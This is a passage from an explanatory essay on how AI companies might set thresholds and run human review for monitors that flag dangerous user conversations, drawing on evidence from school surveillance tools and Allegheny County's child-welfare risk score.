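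The same reasoning gives a much higher threshold for a police referral, which can do serious harm to an innocent user. If a company thought that failing to report a real attacker was four times as bad as reporting a harmless person, it should refer only cases with at least a 20% chance of being real. In the example, the 57 conversations left after review have about a 13% chance of being real, so as a group they would not qualify. A company may therefore need several thresholds for the same model: a low one for showing a helpline, a higher one for review and a very high one for anything that involves the police.

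The method's weak point is p, the estimated probability that a case is real. The method works only if, for example, about 20% of the cases scored at 20% turn out to be real, and AI companies can rarely check this.

### Setting a threshold by review capacity

In practice, the number of available reviewers may determine the threshold. If a company scanned a billion conversations a week with the monitor in the example, it would get about a million flags. At three minutes each, reading them would take more than 1,250 full-time reviewers. A company with 100 reviewers could read about 80,000 flags a week, so it would have to raise the threshold until the monitor produced no more than that, regardless of how harmful each of the two mistakes is.

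*Using Language Models to Detect Alarming Student Responses* (Ormerod, Patel and Wang, 2023) describes a working system that uses capacity in this way. Cambium Assessment, the researchers' employer, runs online school tests and scans students' answers for signs of violence, abuse, severe depression or suicide risk. At peak times the system processes up to 7 million responses a day. Trained reviewers read what it flags and send real cases to the appropriate authorities. The company estimates that about 120 in a million responses are truly alarming.

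To set the threshold, the company first decides what percentage of all responses people can review. It then runs the model on a million typical responses and finds the score that only this percentage of them exceeds. It also checks how many of 1,000 responses that experts confirmed as alarming score above the threshold. The researchers reported recall at several thresholds, and the precision in the table below follows from their base rate.

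| Share of responses reviewed | Flags per million | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 500 | 96.3% | 23% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 97.6% | 12% |
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 99.2% | 2.4% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 99.6% | 1.2% |
| 4% | 40,000 | 99.9% | 0.3% |

The first 500 flags contain about 116 of the 120 alarming responses, so reviewers find one for about every four responses they read. The next 500 flags add between one and two. Going from 1,000 flags to 10,000 adds only two or three more, and reviewers must read nearly 4,000 responses to find each one. Whether to do so depends on how much reviewer time should be spent to find one more suicidal child, which can't be determined from the table. At the peak of 7 million responses a day, the strictest setting requires 3,500 reviews and the 1% setting requires 70,000.

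These results are encouraging, but planned violence is harder to detect in a chatbot conversation. Cambium's reviewers look for statements that are alarming in themselves, usually within a few sentences, and the system doesn't have to predict what a student will do. The recall figures also exclude any kind of alarming response that nobody has ever recognised.

Results like these are also often misread, because precision depends on how common alarming responses are in the data. Cambium raised their share in its training data to about 2% so that the model would have enough examples to learn from. At the 0.1% setting, the model's precision on data with that mixture would be about 96%, compared with 12% in live use. Cambium avoids this problem by reporting recall at a realistic number of flags, but a company that advertised precision on a similarly enriched test set would badly mislead its readers.

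A better model finds more real cases in the same number of reviews. Cambium's new language model caught slightly more alarming responses at the 0.1% setting than its predecessor, an older kind of neural network, had caught at 2%, so reviewers could read one-twentieth as much. In Allegheny, a simple rule that flagged reports involving anyone with at least two other reports in the past year selected 21% of reports, and 15% of those led to a removal within two years. When the AFST model selected the same number of reports, 27% led to a removal.

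The share of cases that reach the AFST's thresholds is also roughly fixed. Each score from 1 to 20 covers 5% of the children's records that the developers used, so scores of 18 to 20 cover the top 15%. About a quarter of reports score that high, because a report gets the score of its highest-scoring child.

### What moving a threshold gives up

Allegheny has loosened its criteria for the low-risk label since 2018. The label originally required a score of 10 or less and no child under 12, and it applied to 4% of reports. By 2024, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services had raised the maximum score to 12 and lowered the age limit to 7. The change should spare more families an investigation, but it also makes closure the default for more reports in which a child may be in danger. Even under the original rule, 7.6% of the reports labelled low-risk in the test data led to a removal within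 two years.

A detector can have a low false positive rate just because it flags very little. *SkillGate* (2026) compares programs that look for malicious "skill" files, which give coding agents instructions or abilities. One competing scanner wrongly flagged only 11 of 1,500 harmless files, or 0.73%, compared with an average of 17 for the paper's own tool. But it did so by flagging only files it rated as critical, and it missed 82% of the malicious ones.

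### Cheap checks before costly ones

A cascade puts a fast, cheap classifier in front of a slower and more accurate one. The first stage has a low threshold and discards only what is clearly harmless, and the second examines the rest. The monitor in the example could be a cascade of this kind:

1. A cheap classifier scans all million conversations. It has 98% recall and a false positive rate of 2%, so it passes on nearly all of the 10 threats and about 20,000 harmless conversations.
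2. A costly reasoning model reads only those. It keeps 92% of the threats and 5% of the harmless conversations, which leaves about 9 threats and 1,000 false flags.
3. Reviewers read the remaining 1,009.

If the reasoning model costs 100 times as much per conversation as the classifier, the cascade costs about 3% as much as running the reasoning model on everything. But the cascade reduces recall, because later stages can't recover a threat that an earlier one discarded. The first threshold should therefore be lower than if the classifier worked alone. Adding stages helps less if they all misclassify the same conversations.

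*Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024) describes how a language model in a review process can decide cases itself, help a person decide, or look for errors in decisions people have already made. The last use could recover some real cases that a reviewer dismissed.

A second stage is more useful if it brings in new information. In a chatbot for schools studied in *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth*, a classifier screens everything students write. When it detects a possible risk, the chatbot asks the student whether it has understood correctly. If the student confirms a severe problem, the system automatically alerts school staff and gives the student a hotline number. If the student says no, a clinician reads the chat within 24 hours to check whether it was a false alarm. Asking is a sensible way to tell a student in crisis from one writing a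 story, and the clinician's review provides some protection against a false denial. Asking would work less well for violence, because someone planning an attack has a strong reason to say no.

### False alarms in schools

The best public figures on false alarms come from school monitoring, which resembles AI conversation monitoring. Companies such as Gaggle scan what students write on school accounts and alert staff to signs of self-harm, violence or other dangers. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* cites a survey in which nine in ten secondary school teachers said their schools used such technology, but notes that no up-to-date public data show how common it is in the United States.

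Lurye (2025), in *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, reported an Associated Press analysis of Gaggle's alerts to the school district in Lawrence, Kansas. The software flagged more than 1,200 incidents in 10 months. School officials judged almost two-thirds to be nonissues, including over 200 that came from homework. In one photography class, Gaggle wrongly detected nudity in students' pictures and deleted the pictures from the students' online storage. One student said she was flagged for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

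The two-thirds figure means precision was a little over one-third. The false positive rate is surely far lower than two-thirds, but nobody can calculate it without knowing how much harmless writing Gaggle scanned.

A precision of one-third is also much higher than the formula would give for planned violence. This is probably because Gaggle looks for many things, some of them fairly common, and because officials could count an alert as a real issue without finding an emergency. School officials said the software had detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. If we guess that it found 60 of them during those 10 months, its precision for imminent threats would be about 5%.

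Other districts' figures are hard to compare. Officers in Polk County, Florida, which has more than 100,000 students, said their school safety program had received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years, and that 72 of them, about one in seven, led to involuntary hospitalisation. A hospitalisation shows only that the authorities considered the student a danger. The program may also have received only the more serious alerts.

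False alarms also add up over time. *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence* reported that in Vancouver, Washington, nearly 2,200 students, about 10% of the district's enrolment, were the subject of a Gaggle alert in one year. At the district's arts school, the share was about one in four, and one student was called to the principal's office over a short story with a mildly violent scene. The higher rate may partly reflect greater distress, but a monitor will probably also flag more fiction as a real threat at a school full of young writers and artists. A counsellor at another of the district's schools saw some value even in false alarms, because they gave her a reason to meet students she didn't know. An AI company's reviewer has no such relationship with the user.

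Lurye noted that monitoring companies closely guard their false-alarm rates, and the Associated Press got the Lawrence data through a public records request. Students who are suing the district over the monitoring also had to fight for records. *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* (Schneider, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 a federal judge ordered the district to pay more than $113,000 of the students' legal fees because it had violated the state's open-records law. The public generally can't use open-records laws to get similar figures from AI companies, because those companies are private.

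The Lawrence Journal-World's *New security system that monitors students’ computer use has ‘inundated’ district* reported that alerts from the Lawrence school district's monitoring system overwhelmed staff soon after the launch. The superintendent and a board member blamed insufficient training. The district later adjusted the settings to reduce false alerts. OpenAI described an adjustment in the opposite direction in August 2025. It said its classifiers had sometimes underestimated the severity of content that they should have blocked, and it was tuning the thresholds so that protections would take effect when they should. Each organisation was correcting the kind of mistake it had noticed, and neither published figures on how much the other kind increased.

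## How a score changes the reviewer's judgement

Reviewers know before they read a flagged conversation that the monitor flagged it. In the calculations so far, reviewers were equally accurate whatever their screens showed. But people tend to follow or resist a machine's output depending on how their employer presents it and what happens to them if they disagree with it. Researchers have observed this in child-welfare offices, where they recorded meetings and sat beside screeners as they worked.

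### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias means following a machine's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. Psychologists distinguish two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on a wrong recommendation, as when a reviewer reports a novelist because the monitor labelled a chapter as an attack plan. An error of omission is failing to act because the machine gave no warning. For example, a monitor might flag a conversation for self-harm and highlight three messages, but not the user's threat against a brother forty messages earlier. A reviewer who reads only around the highlights will miss the threat.

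*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports both errors in a simulated flight task. Volunteers with a reliable but imperfect aid missed events that it didn't flag, and they followed its advice even when it contradicted instruments they knew to be accurate. Volunteers without the aid did better on the monitoring task.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) summarises experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people became less willing to rely on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. They relied on it more when they could alter its predictions even slightly.

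Whether people defer to a score or resist it seems to depend mostly on what other information they have. They defer more when they are unsure or in a hurry, or when checking takes effort. They resist when they have already formed a view, have information the system lacks, or have seen it fail repeatedly. The same person can do both in one afternoon, so it is hard to learn much about either from an average rate of agreement.

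### The number, the default and the override

In the AFST's early years, Allegheny's screeners saw either a numerical score or a notice that the report was a "mandatory screen-in" because the removal score was 18 or higher. Only a supervisor could override a mandatory screen-in, and had to explain the override in writing, while accepting it required no explanation. The developers intended these requirements to make staff think before departing from the score.

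The word "mandatory" was misleading. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), it described a default, which staff followed 61% of the time between December 2016 and November 2018 and overrode the other 39%. An earlier study had put overrides at about a quarter of these cases. Under either estimate, staff did not follow the default blindly, but we can't tell how strongly it influenced them because nobody knows how many of the same reports they would have screened in without it.

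Above the threshold, the exact score seems to have mattered little. In 1,494 mandatory cases, Cheng and Chouldechova found no significant link between the score and the decision after accounting for the details of the report. These scores ranged only from 18 to 20, so the researchers could have missed a small effect.

Protocol labels later replaced the highest and lowest numbers, which stops screeners from reading meaning into the difference between an 18 and a 19. But a label is also a more direct instruction than a number, particularly when the software has already filled in the decision.

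*Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023) compared about 31,000 children reported before the county had any tool with about 20,000 reported between October 2019 and March 2021, when a later version was in use. The chance of an investigation rose by about 2 percentage points, and high-risk protocol cases accounted for the vast majority of the increase, which is what a strong default would produce. However, the county changed other policies over the same years and the pandemic began, and the evaluators could not separate their effects from the tool's. No one has randomly assigned screeners to see a number, a label or a preset decision, so the contribution of each is unknown.

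### Why screeners agree when they disagree

*Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) gives the best account of how staff make the decisions behind these rates. The researchers visited the Allegheny office twice within two weeks and spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors. They watched screeners take 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation using the AFST, and watched two supervisors make 14 decisions. Staff thought aloud as they worked. The sample is small and comes from one office, so the study is better evidence of what can happen there than of how often it happens.

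Several staff members felt pressure not to disagree with the score too often. An internal analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode mandatory screen-ins. Nobody knew of an official limit, but staff believed they had exceeded one in some months. Some admitted agreeing with the tool against their own judgement. One supervisor described helping screeners through such cases because "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool".

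Writing explanations added to the pressure on staff. They found it tedious and doubted that anyone used what they wrote. When administrators did reply, some staff felt the reply only explained why the score had been right. Some had stopped sending comments, and staff thought they disagreed with the tool less often than they used to.

A screener may agree with a wrong score because they trust the tool too much or because they want to avoid trouble, and the records look identical in both cases. Training on the tool's weaknesses might help in the first case. In the second, the screener already thinks the score is wrong, so managers need to stop treating overrides as a fault.

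People are also poor judges of how much a score influences them. One screener told the researchers that the score had never changed their recommendation. The researchers then saw the screener switch from screening out to screening in after seeing a high score, even though it was below the threshold that made screening in mandatory. Surveys that ask reviewers whether the monitor influences them would miss cases like this.

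All four supervisors and some of the screeners found the score useful when they were uncertain, and one participant relied on it more when short of time. They had the most difficulty with scores from about 10 to 14, which they generally disregarded. But those are the cases where the records are ambiguous and a second opinion might help most.

### What screeners guess about the tool

Most of the staff Kawakami and colleagues met knew very little about how the AFST worked, even after using it daily for years. The county publishes detailed documentation for outsiders, but it deliberately told its staff little because it feared they would adjust what they entered to get the score they wanted.

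Staff tried to work out for themselves how the tool scored reports. They bet informally on what a score would be, discussed surprising results with each other, and ran the tool with and without a particular relative to see what changed. Many of their guesses were right, including that repeated earlier reports and younger children raise the score. They also thought that adding people to a report raises it, which is true of parents and alleged perpetrators, but adding children slightly lowers it. One supervisor saw a score drop from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the information entered, and experiences like this made some staff think the tool was unreliable.

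The guesses affected decisions. Screeners discounted a high score if they thought it came from parents reporting each other during a custody fight. In one case, staff overrode a score because the software had counted a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. These corrections look good, but the same habit lets a screener explain away any unwelcome score, and a wrong theory about the tool feels as convincing as a right one. Secrecy also didn't entirely prevent gaming, since one participant avoided listing too many allegation types so as not to push the score up unfairly.

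An AI company faces the same choice about what to tell reviewers. Reviewers who know that their monitor often flags fiction wrongly can correct for it, but they may start dismissing anything that resembles a story. If the company has measured how often each kind of flag is wrong, telling reviewers would probably be better than leaving them to guess.

### Senior and junior screeners

Cheng and Chouldechova tested whether experienced staff are harder to sway, using 28,736 hotline reports that Allegheny received between December 2016 and December 2019. They classed 11 screeners as senior, each of whom had handled at least 300 reports before the AFST was introduced and at least 300 afterwards. Another 16 were classed as junior because they started after the launch and had handled at least 300 reports, and 49 were temporary.

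With the details of the report held constant, each extra point on the score was associated with a higher chance that a screener would screen the report in, by 0.8 percentage points for senior screeners and 1.1 for juniors. Between a score of 1 and a score of 20, that adds up to about 15 percentage points for seniors and 21 for juniors. Temporary staff did not differ significantly from seniors, which does not easily fit a simple theory that experience makes screeners less susceptible to the score's influence.

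Seniors also screened in more reports than juniors overall. The estimates imply a gap of about 10 percentage points at the lowest score and 4 at the highest. This makes it hard to tell whether juniors trusted the tool more or seniors had a lower threshold for investigating.

The researchers had no reliable record of which children were in danger, so they could not determine whether the group that agreed more closely with the score made better or worse decisions. Agreement also doesn't prove that the score influenced the screeners, because they and the model use some of the same records and can reach the same conclusion separately. The finding is still a reason for concern about staff who have never done the job without a score. At an AI company, every reviewer could soon be in that position, because nobody reviews conversations at this scale without a monitor to select them.

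### A score without a default

*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) studies a large county in the western United States that introduced a score in December 2021 without Allegheny's defaults. Vaithianathan also helped to develop the AFST. In the county, teams of a supervisor and up to three caseworkers meet for an hour to discuss up to four reports. Because of a technical limitation, the software could show the score only in morning sessions. Teams saw a number from 1 to 20, a colour from green to red and a category from "very low" to "very high", with no recommended decision.

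The researchers found modest effects in about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023, each representing one child in one report. Access to the score reduced investigations of low-risk reports and moved some towards a less intrusive kind of assessment. It did not change decisions on high-risk reports, and the effects faded over time even though teams consulted the score more often.

The evidence is weaker than the number of observations suggests. The main regressions use only 6,845 of them. The study describes a difference-in-differences design, which would compare how morning and afternoon decisions each changed after the launch, but according to its limitations section, unreliable timestamps made this impossible. After the launch, morning teams screened in 48% of cases and afternoon teams 37%, although the average risk score was the same. That gap is the opposite of the reported effect,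 so the sessions must have differed in some way besides the score. In the most detailed model, using the tool was associated with a drop of about 9 percentage points in investigations of low-risk reports and nearly as large a drop for medium-risk ones, but the differences between these groups and very-low-risk reports were only marginally significant.

The researchers also compared reports just above and just below each category threshold. Crossing from orange to red, or from "high" to "very high", was associated with more investigations. Crossing from "very low" to "low" was associated with fewer, which has no obvious explanation, so chance may explain some of these results. The red label may well have had an effect of its own, but data from one county isn't enough to establish that.

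Allegheny's staff thought they had become less likely to disagree with their tool over the years, while in the western county the tool's influence faded. This may be because Allegheny set a default, asked for written reasons and counted overrides, and the western county did none of these. Haim and Vaithianathan describe a dilemma in which a purely advisory score may change nothing, while a rule that gives the score force also makes it harder for staff to correct.

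### When the score comes last

Douglas County, Colorado, told its teams to discuss each report and reach a first view before looking at the score. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues analysed transcripts of 41 meetings covering 207 reports in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (2026). As part of a randomised trial, teams had access to a score for some of the reports. They spent about 12 minutes on each report.

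When the score matched their view, caseworkers took it as confirmation and moved on. The researchers saw no one question a score that agreed with the team. When it didn't, caseworkers usually looked for a fault in the tool, such as too much weight on old records or a lack of information about the family's present situation. They called mid-range scores "useless". One team screened out a report despite a score of 19, reasoning that the child had food and soap and had got home from school.

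Only two decisions changed because of a score. In one, a team saw a score of 16 and reconsidered injuries it had been unable to explain. In the other, caseworkers saw a score of 20 and alerted the colleagues already looking into the family. Both changes were towards more investigation, as we would expect if staff fear missing an abused child more than making a needless visit.

The recordings date from soon after the tool's introduction, and the teams knew researchers would study them. Even so, the recordings are the clearest evidence that it matters whether a team sees the score before or after forming a view. A team that has already committed to a view is hard to persuade. This protects its independence, but it also means the team may disregard a correct score.

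### Reading mostly false alarms

This evidence doesn't show how reviewers would judge AI conversations when almost all of them are harmless, because no child-welfare study tests that condition. Allegheny's staff screened in 42% of the reports that Cheng and Chouldechova studied. In the previous section's hypothetical example, only 9 of the 1,009 conversations sent to reviewers are real threats.

Research on visual search suggests that reviewers miss more threats when threats are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects in a task modelled on airport baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. This rise in misses is called the low-prevalence effect. People who rarely find anything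 get used to answering "no" and tend to stop looking sooner. If reviewers of the imaginary queue behaved the same way, they would miss about three of the nine threats, compared with fewer than one if half of their cases were real.

Reading a conversation differs from scanning an image of a bag, though, because the meaning of "threat" can expand, whereas a knife is either there or not. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018), volunteers who were shown fewer and fewer threatening faces started to call neutral faces threatening. Volunteers also started to reject innocuous research proposals as unethical once unethical ones became rare. Reviewers who seldom see a real plan might likewise start upholding flags on dark fiction.

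Both effects could occur in the same team. A reviewer may overlook a threat that is hard to find in a long chat, and judge an ambiguous one too severely when it is easy to find. A company can't assume that the two errors cancel out, because they affect different users.

Alert fatigue is a related problem, in which people pay less attention to warnings because so many have been irrelevant. The best figures come from medicine. *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (van der Sijs and colleagues, 2006) reviewed earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. Many of those overrides were correct, because the alerts didn't matter for the patient. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) found that clinicians' acceptance of reminders dropped by 30% with each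 additional reminder in the same visit. This drop is harder to explain as good judgement, because a reminder doesn't become less relevant when others appear beside it.

Because of the two problems, the monitor's precision can affect how many threats reviewers miss as well as their workload. If a company lowers its threshold to catch more threats, false alarms make up a larger share of the queue, and reviewers may then miss more of the threats that the monitor was already flagging.

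### What a conversation reviewer might see

Kawakami and colleagues warn that laboratory studies often give the machine all the information the person has and more, which makes the machine look better. Conversation review is closer to the laboratory than to a child-abuse hotline, because the reviewer and the monitor mostly work from the same text. Reviewers will therefore probably be less independent of the score than child-welfare staff are.

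The least information a reviewer can be given is the flag's category. This saves time, but it also influences how they read the conversation. A question about office opening hours looks like reconnaissance when labelled "planned violence" and like research when labelled "fiction". The category also draws attention to one danger, which makes reviewers more likely to miss others.

A severity score anchors the reviewer's own estimate, which means the reviewer starts from the score and tends to adjust too little. If the child-welfare pattern holds, reviewers will defer most to extreme scores and ignore those in the middle. Colour-coding may increase their deference to the highest scores. The score is useful for deciding which conversations people read first, but the software can sort the queue by severity without displaying the number.

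A model-written summary is riskier because it can replace the evidence. "User describes a plan to attack a workplace" may accurately describe forty messages but omit the one that mentions chapter six, which suggests the plan is fiction. A reviewer with three minutes may not read the original conversation. A fluent summary looks complete, whereas the AFST gives screeners only a score, which is so obviously incomplete that they know they must look at the report. OpenAI's notes on warning signs in earlier conversations are also model-written summaries, though OpenAI built them to guide ChatGPT's replies.

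Companies also decide how much work reviewers must do to uphold or dismiss a flag. Reading 1,009 flags at three minutes each takes about 50 hours. If reviewers had to spend two more minutes justifying every dismissal, as Allegheny's supervisors must justify an override, the 1,000 false alarms would add 33 hours, and tired reviewers would have a reason to uphold weak flags. A company is more likely to require a written case before a police referral, which is sensible but makes dismissal the quicker choice. In a queue with hardly any real threats, dismissal will also nearly always look correct.

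The Douglas County procedure offers a partial remedy. Reviewers could read the conversation and record a verdict before seeing the severity score and summary, and the conversation would get a second look if the verdict and score disagreed. This takes more time, and reviewers would still know that the monitor had flagged the conversation, but it would at least leave a record of their judgement from before they saw the score and summary.

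### Experiments with language-model assistance

Language models can give reasons, which the AFST could not, and some researchers expect this to help. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) recommends that models sort easy cases from hard ones and show moderators the policy clauses that apply, so that moderators can concentrate on questions of judgement. That would reduce the work of checking a conversation against a long rulebook. But it might also narrow the reviewer's attention to the clauses shown, and a reason can make a wrong flag more persuasive.

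*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, supports that worry. It describes an experiment in which people used an AI assistant to check the factual accuracy of AI-written text. They relied on the assistant too much when it displayed its verdict, explanation and confidence. When it showed only search results and evidence, their trust better matched its reliability. For conversation review, this favours highlighting the relevant messages over showing a conclusion. The parallel is imperfect because a reviewer can't look up a user's intent the way a fact-checker can look up a date.

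A model can also comment after the person has decided. At ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference, a language model gave optional feedback on vague or mistaken passages in more than 20,000 randomly selected peer reviews, and 27% of the reviewers who received it revised their text. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* proposes using similar agents to check moderators' written justifications. Feedback given at this stage can't influence the person's first judgement, but it can prompt them to reconsider, and the ICLR result shows that some do. However, better-written reasons don't necessarily mean better decisions, and the result may not apply to reviewers who handle a thousand cases a week.

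In *ComplLLM* (2026), participants read 28 conversations between people and a language model and judged whether the model's last reply was toxic, rating their confidence each time. Everyone worked under four conditions. In one, they saw only a model's prediction. In another, they saw patterns that the model had picked out as adding to an existing human judgement, such as "promotes violence" or "offers safe alternative", each with a short excerpt and a one-sentence explanation. Because the same people worked under every condition, the comparison doesn't depend on who was assigned to which. An AI company could test its own review screens this way, using its own reviewers and old flags whose outcomes it knows, with real threats as rare as they are in the queue.

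## Whether reviewers catch wrong scores

A company relies on human review mainly to correct the machine's mistakes. It would be unethical to test this by deliberately giving child-welfare staff wrong scores, but a software fault in Allegheny County gave them wrong scores by accident until February 2019. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) uses the fault to study how call screeners respond to wrong scores.

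### How the fault changed the scores

When a screener ran the AFST, the software looked up the family's history in the county's databases. For some inputs the lookup wrongly returned zero, so a mother with three earlier hotline reports could be scored as if she had none. The calculation itself was correct, but because the inputs were wrong, the score was usually too low. Some other mismatches arose because people's roles changed as a case developed, for example when the county later identified a different adult as the alleged perpetrator.

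The researchers compared each report's shown score, which the screener saw, with its correct score, which the model produced later from the right inputs. "Correct" means only that the model had the right data. Screeners didn't know about the fault, according to Cheng and Chouldechova, but they could open the databases that held the true records.

The 2020 study compared decisions from between August 2016 and December 2017 with those from the 19 months before the launch. The researchers left out reports without a score, reports that the law required the county to investigate, and reports about families already under investigation, because staff had no real choice in those cases. That left 11,802 hotline reports, with 27,575 records of individual children.

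In an expanded version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova counted the errors in the scores shown for 10,946 reports received after the launch. Only 22% of the scores were exactly right, while 53% were too low and 24% too high. Most errors were small, and about one in ten was larger than five points. But near the threshold of 18, even a small error could change whether a report got the "mandatory screen-in" label. Of the 2,849 reports that should have had the label, 1,958 appeared without it. Only 41 reports had the label when they shouldn't have.

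### What screeners did with wrong scores

Screeners paid some attention to the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the overall share of reports screened in stayed at around 45% after the launch, but among reports whose correct score called for the mandatory label, it rose from 58% to 71%.

Screeners coped well with scores that were too low. Among reports with a shown score of 11 to 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those the tool had underestimated and around 30% of the rest. If they had relied on the score alone, they would have treated the two groups alike. They also investigated about 30% of the reports with the lowest shown scores, but rarely investigated reports whose correct score was in the lowest range.

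Investigators' later findings support these decisions. In the same 11 to 15 band, the county opened a case and offered services for more than half of the underestimated reports that staff screened in, compared with 15% of the others. Investigators don't see the score, so they weren't just agreeing with a corrected version of it.

Missing labels seem to have done little harm either. Staff screened in about 77% of the reports that should have had the mandatory label, and the rate was about the same whether or not the label appeared. In the 2020 analysis, this was true even when the removal score shown to staff was more than 12 points too low.

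The pattern was different for scores that were too high. Staff screened in 66% of all reports shown as mandatory and 57% of those wrongly shown as mandatory. The difference is in the right direction, but more than half of the families whose reports were wrongly labeled still faced an investigation. Below the highest band, staff screened in overestimated reports about as often as correctly scored ones, so they generally did not correct inflated scores.

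Even the drop from 66% to 57% is uncertain. If the second figure rests on about 41 reports, as the expanded version suggests, chance could move it by 15 percentage points either way. Fogliato and colleagues estimated that a wrongly shown label multiplied the odds of screening in by about 2.4. When staff screened in such reports, the county was less likely to provide services or reopen a case. Neither result was statistically significant by the researchers' standard, but together they hint at automation bias when the tool gave its firmest instruction.

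Cheng and Chouldechova found the same imbalance in 14,475 reports from December 2016 to July 2018. Screeners were 12 percentage points more likely to screen in a report if its score was too low, but only up to 4 points less likely if it was too high, after controlling for the shown score and the details of the report. The researchers describe overestimates as "sticky".

One likely reason is that screeners worry more about leaving a child in danger than about investigating a family needlessly. Scores that are too low may also be easier to spot, because they conflict with something in the file, such as a list of earlier reports. A screener can recognise an inflated score only by noticing that nothing in the file explains it. Some overestimates may also have been too small to notice.

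### Working around an error without noticing it

These results are encouraging, but they don't show that screeners recognised which scores were wrong. The faulty lookups returned zero, which could only change the score of a family with something on record, so families with long histories were especially likely to get scores that were too low. A screener who read the records without looking at the score would also have investigated more of those families.

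In a regression that accounted only for the shown score, Cheng and Chouldechova found that screeners were 27 points more likely to screen in an underestimated report. The gap shrank to the 12 points above when the regression also included the details of the report, the supervisor and the month. Much of the apparent correction was therefore a response to ordinary features of the report, such as the type of allegation.

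Fogliato and colleagues also compared reports with the same correct score. The odds of being screened in were about 1.7 times as high for underestimated reports as for correctly scored ones. If screeners had merely undone the fault, the odds would have been the same. The odds that the county then offered services or reopened a case were about 2.8 times as high for the underestimated reports, which suggests that these families faced dangers that even the correct score didn't capture. Screeners were probably responding to those dangers in reports where the score shown was also too low.

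The Douglas County caseworkers show that reviewers can decide independently of a score without detecting when it is wrong. Eiermann and colleagues found no significant association between the score and the decision in the meetings they transcribed, so scores, whether right or wrong, would hardly have affected these teams. The caseworkers' explanations for surprising scores were also often mistaken. One thought a score was probably low because the only thing on file was a drink-driving charge, but the Douglas County tool didn't use parents' criminal records.

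Treating the correct score as the truth is also a problem, because it is still a prediction of what agencies and courts will do. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) compared decisions made by staff using the AFST with those the tool would have made alone, and judged both against the outcomes the tool predicts. In the first analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and staff for 46.5%. The county then supplied new data, which included scores corrected for the fault and different rules for excluding reports. On these data, staff were right for 50.4% and the tool for 48.4%. The researchers concluded that they could no longer say which was more accurate. A screener who departs from the correct score may therefore be right.

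The study is also retrospective, and nobody has been able to reproduce the fault. The researchers could not remove one feature of the office at a time to see which features protected families.

Perhaps the most worrying detail for an AI company is that screeners worked with faulty scores for so long without knowing it. They could make a good decision about a family while the software stayed broken. Similarly, reviewers of AI conversations may sensibly dismiss a bad flag without telling the engineers that something is wrong with the monitor.

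### Race and poverty

The researchers also checked whether staff overrode the tool more readily for some families than for others. The table gives the share of reports screened in, according to Fogliato and colleagues. The last column is hypothetical and assumes the county had investigated the same number of reports but chosen those with the highest shown scores.

| | Before the tool | Staff with the tool | Tool alone |
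|---|---|---|---|
| Reports with a Black child | 68% | 62% | 66% |
| Other reports | 59% | 53% | 51% |
| Poorer neighbourhoods | 66% | 58% | 65% |
| Other neighbourhoods | 61% | 57% | 54% |

The racial gap was 9 percentage points both before and after the launch, but would have been 15 if the tool had decided alone. The gap between poorer and other neighbourhoods fell from 5 points to 1, though the launch had no significant effect on it in the regression. With the tool alone, it would have been 11. Staff did not appear to follow the score more closely for one group than for another. The gaps were smaller than the tool's because staff used information besides the score. However, the tool-alone figures are based on the faulty scores, so they don't show how a properly working tool would have behaved.

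Cheng and Chouldechova also found that the fault was more likely to make scores too high for white children. Among reports with the same displayed score, screeners were 3.5 percentage points more likely to screen in a report about a Black child. When the researchers accounted for whether each score was too high or too low, the difference fell to 0.2 points and was no longer significant. An auditor who didn't know about the fault could easily have blamed the screeners for a difference the software had created.

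### What probably helped the screeners

De-Arteaga and colleagues think the most important protection was screeners' own access to the evidence. Screeners heard the caller's account and could look up the same records that the software had misread. They also had time to do so, since handling a call and writing the report takes 25 to 35 minutes on average.

A conversation reviewer has less information to work with. OpenAI may give its reviewers more context than the monitor used, particularly if the monitor judged a single message. But all of that context comes from the same user's activity on the same service, and the reviewer cannot question anyone and may have only a few minutes.

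Information from outside the records may become more valuable once an algorithm has processed them. In a randomised trial, *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) found that workers with access to an algorithm shifted their discussions towards matters that complemented its inputs. Reviewers of AI conversations often couldn't do the same, because they would have no information beyond the conversation itself.

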